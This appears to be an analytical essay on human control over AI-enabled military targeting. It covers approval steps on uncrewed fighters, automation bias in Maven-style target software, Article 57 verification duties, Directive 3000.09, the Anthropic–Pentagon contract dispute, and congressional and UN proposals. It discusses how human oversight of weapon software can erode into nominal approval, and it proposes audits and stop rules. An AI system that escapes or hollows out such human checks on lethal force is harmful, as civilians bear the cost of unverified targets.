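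A rival's decision to remove human approval also creates less pressure to follow if the rival's weapons then perform badly, for example by shooting down many of its own aircraft. But each side might assume the other's system works and copy it before either has good evidence.

### A small change to the software

Once software finds the target, positions the aircraft and prepares the missile, the human may only have to send a single message of approval. A programmer could easily remove the wait for that message. McMullen's AI agents, for instance, already determine when to shoot, since they request permission to do so.

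The new aircraft are designed so that their software is easy to change. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* reports that different companies' mission software can work on different airframes. In February 2026, a Fury switched from one company's program to another's during a single flight and ran the same test tasks with both.

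This premise is largely right about the code, but the rest of the job is harder than it implies. McMullen said that creating AI agents had been easier than integrating them with old hardware and data links. An aircraft that fires without approval would also need its own reliable way to recognise friends, civilians and surrendering enemies, whom an operator might otherwise notice. However, because the code is easy to change, a reckless commander could skip that work in wartime.

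### Why approval has lasted

Patriot's automatic mode has existed for decades, yet armed forces have not extended automatic fire from air defence to most attacks on ground targets. The restrictions on Patriot crews after the 2003 shootdowns show that commanders will even reverse automation when its mistakes become too serious.

This history is less reassuring than it first appears because, until recently, commanders had little temptation to delegate attacks to software. It could not recognise a truck well enough for anyone to consider letting it attack trucks alone.

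Software errors remain another reason to keep a person in the decision to fire. When DASH software proposed an infrared weapon for a target under cloud, an operator who knew the weather could refuse it. If the software fired immediately on its own recommendation, such a mistake would waste a weapon or, worse, kill the wrong people. This argument will weaken gradually as software improves, but Maven's false alarms suggest that software will take longer to become reliable at identifying targets on the ground than at identifying missiles in flight.

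Commanders also have a personal interest in keeping control. Hepworth and colleagues quote Australian doctrine, under which a commander holds responsibility, authority and accountability. The captain of *Gettysburg* had to answer for his decision despite faulty equipment, and an officer whose aircraft chose its own target would probably have to answer for that too. But an officer may also have to answer for aircraft lost because approval came too slowly.

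There is strong evidence that networks make autonomous weapons easier to build, because an autonomous aircraft can use the same tracks, weapon controls and planning software as one that waits for permission. Networks would make such weapons inevitable only if commanders and governments always found the delay of waiting unacceptable, and they have often accepted it, especially when attacking fixed targets. Autonomy is more likely to spread unevenly. The case for it is strongest in dogfights, in attacks on radars and in shooting down incoming missiles, and weakest in attacks on buildings and people.

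### When approval means very little

A person could also keep formal approval while deciding less and less. The Air Force's announcement of the Fury's first shot, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, gives some reason for concern. It states that the aircraft will not use weapons autonomously and that the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator." But in the same announcement, General Dale White, who oversees major weapons programs, said the tests supported the idea that the aircraft could "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters."

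The two statements are compatible if the pilot chooses a target and software handles the steps of launching the missile. But "parameters" could cover very different orders.

| The pilot's order | Who chooses the target | What the pilot cannot know when giving it |
|---|---|---|
| Fire at track 12 now | The pilot | Whether the label on track 12 is right, unless another sensor can check it |
| Fire at track 12 if it crosses this line | The pilot | What track 12 will be doing when it crosses |
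| Fire at any enemy fighter in this area for ten minutes | The aircraft | Which aircraft will enter the area |

In every case, a person makes a decision before the missile is launched, so an official could truthfully say that a person authorised the launch. But the order covering a whole area would make the aircraft an autonomous weapon, because the aircraft would select its own target after the pilot's last action. The announcement does not specify which kinds of order the Air Force will allow. McMullen's practice of requiring a request before each shot is closest to the order to fire immediately at track 12.

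Even that order can rest on little information. If only the drone's sensors can see the target, a pilot 80 kilometres away may have just a label that reads "hostile" and a button to press. The pilot can then meet Borger's requirement that the operator confirm the target's status only if the drone also sends pictures or radar data and the pilot has time to look at them.

Wood and colleagues argue that criticisms of one kind of military AI do not always apply to another. For example, a ban on autonomous weapons would not affect a pilot who approves every recommendation without checking. That is a failure of decision support, where automation bias is the usual risk. Testers could measure this bias by planting wrong labels in exercises. If pilots approved 18 of 20 planted errors, they would have caught only a tenth of them.

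### Setting limits before launch

Hepworth and colleagues propose that people make more of the judgments before the mission. They argue that "meaningful human control", a popular standard for military AI, assumes fairly simple machines and close supervision. They expect people to move from control towards command as each person directs more machines. Their model is mission command, in which a leader explains the purpose of an operation, states how much risk is acceptable and lets subordinates decide how to achieve the goal.

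The limits on an uncrewed fighter would have to be things its software can measure. A pilot might allow it to fire at most two missiles in the next 20 minutes, inside an area of 40 by 60 kilometres, and only at aircraft that two different sensors identify as enemy fighters. The order could also forbid any shot after the link fails. Jamming the link would then prevent some shots at enemy fighters, so a commander might relax this last limit far out at sea and keep it near an airline route.

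Mission command works among people partly because subordinates understand more than their orders contain. A pilot told to attack trucks on a road would probably notice that the trucks were full of refugees, even if the order never mentioned refugees. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, and answer "Yes and No" to whether machines can meet several of the principles of mission command.

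Limits also depend on the information used to set and apply them. The Tornado's IFF equipment had probably failed, so a rule against firing at aircraft that identified themselves as friendly would not have protected it. A rule against firing along the route used by returning aircraft might have protected it. If planners had used the old target record to draw an area around the naval base in Minab, that area would have included the school.

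If an airliner turns towards the area, the pilot can shrink it or cancel the order, but only while the link works. Once the link fails, the aircraft has only the limits already set, so whoever sets them must plan for the airliner beforehand.

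## Rules on who must decide

A commander who sets limits for an uncrewed aircraft must also obey the law of armed conflict, which applies to every attack regardless of equipment. The law requires the people planning an attack to check the target, but it sets no minimum time for the check and does not restrict which software may propose the target. American policy adds a special review for autonomous weapons, but this review mostly does not cover software that only proposes targets.

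### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is neither a civilian nor a civilian object. The United States never joined the protocol, but Just Security treats this duty as customary law, which binds even countries outside the treaty.

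What is feasible depends on time, resources and conditions. A Patriot crew with 23 seconds to decide can do little more than look at the track. Planners who want to hit a building next week can compare old and new satellite pictures, so the law requires much more of them.

Article 52 adds that a target must be military "in the circumstances ruling at the time", so a correct classification from years ago is not enough. If there is doubt about a place that civilians normally use, such as a school, attackers must presume that it is civilian. But this presumption offers little protection when the target record lists a school as a naval facility, because reviewers who trust the record have no reason to doubt that the site is military.

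When an attack is based on a wrong record, as in the strike on the school in Minab, lawyers ask separately whether the target was in fact military and whether the attacker reasonably believed it was lawful. The school was not military, so Just Security considers the strike unlawful on its face. The more lenient American position accepts a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target was lawful, because commanders can act only on the information they have.

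The planners also had to take all feasible precautions. According to Just Security, it is hard to see how they did, since the building could not move and commercial satellite images showed that it had changed. Failing to check would itself be a violation, and it would weaken the good-faith defence, because a belief is less reasonable if the people who held it skipped an easy check.

Criminal guilt is harder to establish. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, prosecutors would have to prove intent and knowledge, and even gross negligence would not be enough. The United States has not joined that treaty either. A commander can also be liable for consciously disregarding clear information about a crime. According to Just Security, this was unlikely to apply without evidence that commanders had received a specific warning. CNN's sources later alleged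 that commanders bypassed warnings, but a commander who receives a general alert that intelligence is old has not been told that a building is a school.

Prosecution is easier under American military law, because a service member can be guilty of dereliction of duty through negligence alone. Prosecutors would still have to tie the failure to a particular person, which could be difficult when one analyst's note was in an unconnected tool and several later reviewers left the entry unchanged.

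### Duties along the kill chain

The law imposes different duties as an attack proceeds. The table matches the main ones to the steps of the kill chain.

| Step | Main duty | What the law leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Take constant care to spare civilians | How accurate the software that proposes targets must be |
| Fix | Do everything feasible to verify that the target is military | An exact age limit for the evidence |
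| Track | Make sure the target is still military when the attack happens | How often to check again |
| Target | Reject attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, and choose weapons that reduce it | How long the review must take |
| Engage | Cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out not to be military | Whether someone must be watching |
| Assess | Investigate credible allegations of serious violations | When to publish the findings |

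American targeting doctrine fills some of these gaps. According to Just Security, it requires current target data, and officers are supposed to review intelligence from all sources instead of accepting an inherited database entry. If the planners of the Minab strike had followed that doctrine, they would probably have found the school.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon has a separate policy for autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The 2023 version defines autonomous weapons as systems that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

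The directive does not ban such weapons. Michael Horowitz was the Pentagon official in charge of the 2023 update and later co-wrote the West Point study of automation bias. He told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon system.

U.S. policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the phrase has never had a clear definition. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2018 that "appropriate" was a flexible term because no single level of judgment suits every situation. This flexibility is reasonable, but it also lets an officer argue that choosing an area and a ten-minute period was enough judgment, even if the aircraft then chose whom to attack.

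The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires senior officials to approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development and again before troops receive it. A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets differ substantially from those already approved. For example, approval for an autonomous aircraft to attack enemy fighters over the sea would not cover attacks on trucks.

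Some weapons are exempt from this senior review. The most important exemption covers operator-supervised defences that protect bases or ships from sudden or massed attacks by missiles and other equipment. Patriot and Aegis provide this kind of defence. The deputy defense secretary can also waive most of the review when there is an urgent military need.

Outsiders cannot tell how strict the reviews are. DefenseScoop spent months in 2023 asking whether any weapon had gone through one, and the Pentagon would not give details.

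On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* says the order was meant to keep up with rapidly changing AI. The previous revision had taken more than ten years, which is a good reason for a regular schedule. Senator Ruben Gallego worried about what a hurried revision might remove, and asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter how the Pentagon would limit the risks if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

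### Why targeting software falls outside the directive

If a pilot orders an uncrewed jet to fire at any enemy fighter in an area, the jet is an autonomous weapon under the directive and needs both senior approvals. The Maven Smart System does not meet the definition, because a commander approves each strike. The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets a person has selected, but Maven is a headquarters platform, not a weapon.

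The distinction makes sense if the commander examines each recommendation, but less sense if the commander quickly approves a long list. Maven has affected far more attacks than any uncrewed jet. In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), the commentator Brian Hudson writes that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

CSIS proposes treating the software kill chain as a weapon system, which would require a new definition. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) prefers to update the existing definitions. A very broad definition could be unworkable because it could cover software that produces weather forecasts and fuel tables, which also influence which targets a staff chooses. A rule covering only software that nominates or ranks particular targets would avoid this problem and still include Maven.

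### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

Anthropic tried to limit the military's use of Claude by contract. Its $200 million agreement with the Pentagon, signed in July 2025, prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans," according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use." Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed, based on a later court opinion. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new term. The company refused on 26 February, two days before the war on Iran began. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a significant supply chain risk, and on 6 March the Pentagon ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within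 180 days.

The Pentagon's reasons came largely from a memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary. Michael cited the refusal itself, Anthropic's ability to change the model, and an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael wrote that the episode raised concern that Anthropic might disable its software. That concern is reasonable for a military that depends on the software in wartime.

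Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch.'" Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in February that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. The company had also stated its limits openly in the contract, which is different from secretly disabling a product.

The Pentagon had used two laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts. On 27 August a federal judge in California set aside one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

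The majority held that the second law covers anyone who might manipulate a product so that it stops performing its function, whatever the motive. The judges accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions," but reasoned that even without a kill switch, the company shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the Pentagon cannot use an old version forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deceptive and subversive acts, because it lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage." She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

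On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. The designation upheld in September remains in place.

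Neither outcome would much change how people check proposed targets. Anthropic's terms banned autonomous warfare, but press reports describe Claude helping to rank targets in Iran for people to approve, which the terms apparently allowed. The terms therefore left much the same gap as Directive 3000.09. A supplier's terms are also a fragile safeguard, because the Pentagon can buy from a competitor. But without them, the only limits are the law and the Pentagon's own policies, and the Pentagon can rewrite its policies.

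### Proposals in Congress

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee added detailed rules on autonomous weapons and military AI to its draft of the annual defence bill. According to Liang, the rules would require that operators be able to supervise and stop the systems, and that the systems record the data and logic used to select targets. The bill would also make the directive's review process a legal requirement and ban AI from deciding to launch nuclear weapons.

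The Senate draft would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The near misses could be especially useful. If reviewers regularly caught schools and clinics on target lists, the repository would show that the underlying database was unreliable before anyone bombed a school or clinic.

But the draft does not specify what human judgment should involve, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out. The draft also gives more work to DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent testing office, just as the Pentagon has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

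The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon, but it deals more directly with systems like Maven. Hudson reports that it would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to software that supports or materially influences target development, weapon selection and recommendations to attack. Neither version was law by 3 December, when the Washington Sun reported that Congress was still considering what to include in the annual bill.

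Hudson wants Congress to go further and adopt a "civilian stop rule." The rule would suspend the software in comparable missions when there is credible evidence that it gravely harmed civilians, and would require an independent review and a public explanation. He compares this to software companies that stop releasing new features when a service fails too often.

Suspending Maven everywhere could halt most of an air campaign, or push staff back to slower methods that also produce errors. Hudson would limit the suspension to comparable missions, which reduces this problem. After Minab, for example, commanders could have suspended planned strikes on buildings listed in old records while continuing to attack missile launchers they could see. It is harder to decide who should judge whether the evidence is credible. If the command that carried out the strike is the judge, it could avoid a suspension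 by taking months to investigate.

### Britain, NATO and the UN talks

Britain's 2022 defence AI policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can meet this requirement by supervising the weapon live or by setting limits beforehand. Like the American directive, the policy could therefore permit an aircraft to choose targets within an approved area.

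NATO's 2021 principles for responsible use cover military AI in general, not just weapons, so they apply to software that proposes targets. They require AI to be lawful, reliable and traceable, and people must be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. The principles are too general to settle how long an officer should spend on each proposed target.

International talks have focused on autonomous weapons. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member countries and decides by consensus, so any country can block an agreement. Before the review conference in Geneva in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules. More than 100 countries wanted a new law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

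The conference ended on 21 November without a commitment to binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that countries agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Bot Mutiny, summarising the Guardian, attributes this result to Russian objections, while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes it to both Russia and the United States. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement", but campaigners dismissed it as two more years of delay.

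Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as governments did to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997. That would avoid the Russian and American vetoes, but the treaty would bind only the countries that joined. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would also leave out the software involved in most of the strikes on Iran.

### What four kinds of check would secure

Most of these rules and proposals rely on at least one of four checks: a signature, a minimum review time, a record of what reviewers did, and an independent audit.

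| Check | What it secures | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | A named person is responsible for the strike | The person may have seen only a label and a map reference |
| Minimum time | Staff cannot approve targets faster than a set rate | Staff may wait without checking, or study the wrong evidence |
| Record of checks | Others can see what evidence reviewers used and how old it was | Staff may fill it in carelessly, and nobody may read it |
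| Independent audit | Outsiders can find errors that the whole staff missed | It may come too late, or commanders may ignore it |

Requiring a signature would probably have made little difference at Minab, since a senior commander normally approves targets of that kind. A minimum review time would have helped only if a reviewer had used it to compare new pictures with old ones.

A record of checks could have been more useful if it had included the date when someone last confirmed the building's use. The approving commander would then have seen a blank or a date several years old. The software could also hold back any building last checked more than, say, 90 days earlier. Officers would need a way to override this, but the software would record the officer's name and reason each time for investigators.

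An audit works best before a war. Suppose a database has 5,000 sites and 1.4 percent of them are no longer military. If auditors recheck 200 at random, they will find about three bad entries on average and have a 94 percent chance of finding at least one. Although they would have only a 4 percent chance of checking any particular school, finding three errors would suggest that about 15 in every 1,000 planned targets are wrong, which is a strong reason to recheck the whole list. Auditors also need some power to make commanders act, because the school's entry in the real database was not corrected after the Government Accountability Office's 2020 warning about that database.

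For mobile targets, software can save the video and label that the officer saw without delaying the attack, and auditors can examine a sample of these cases afterwards.
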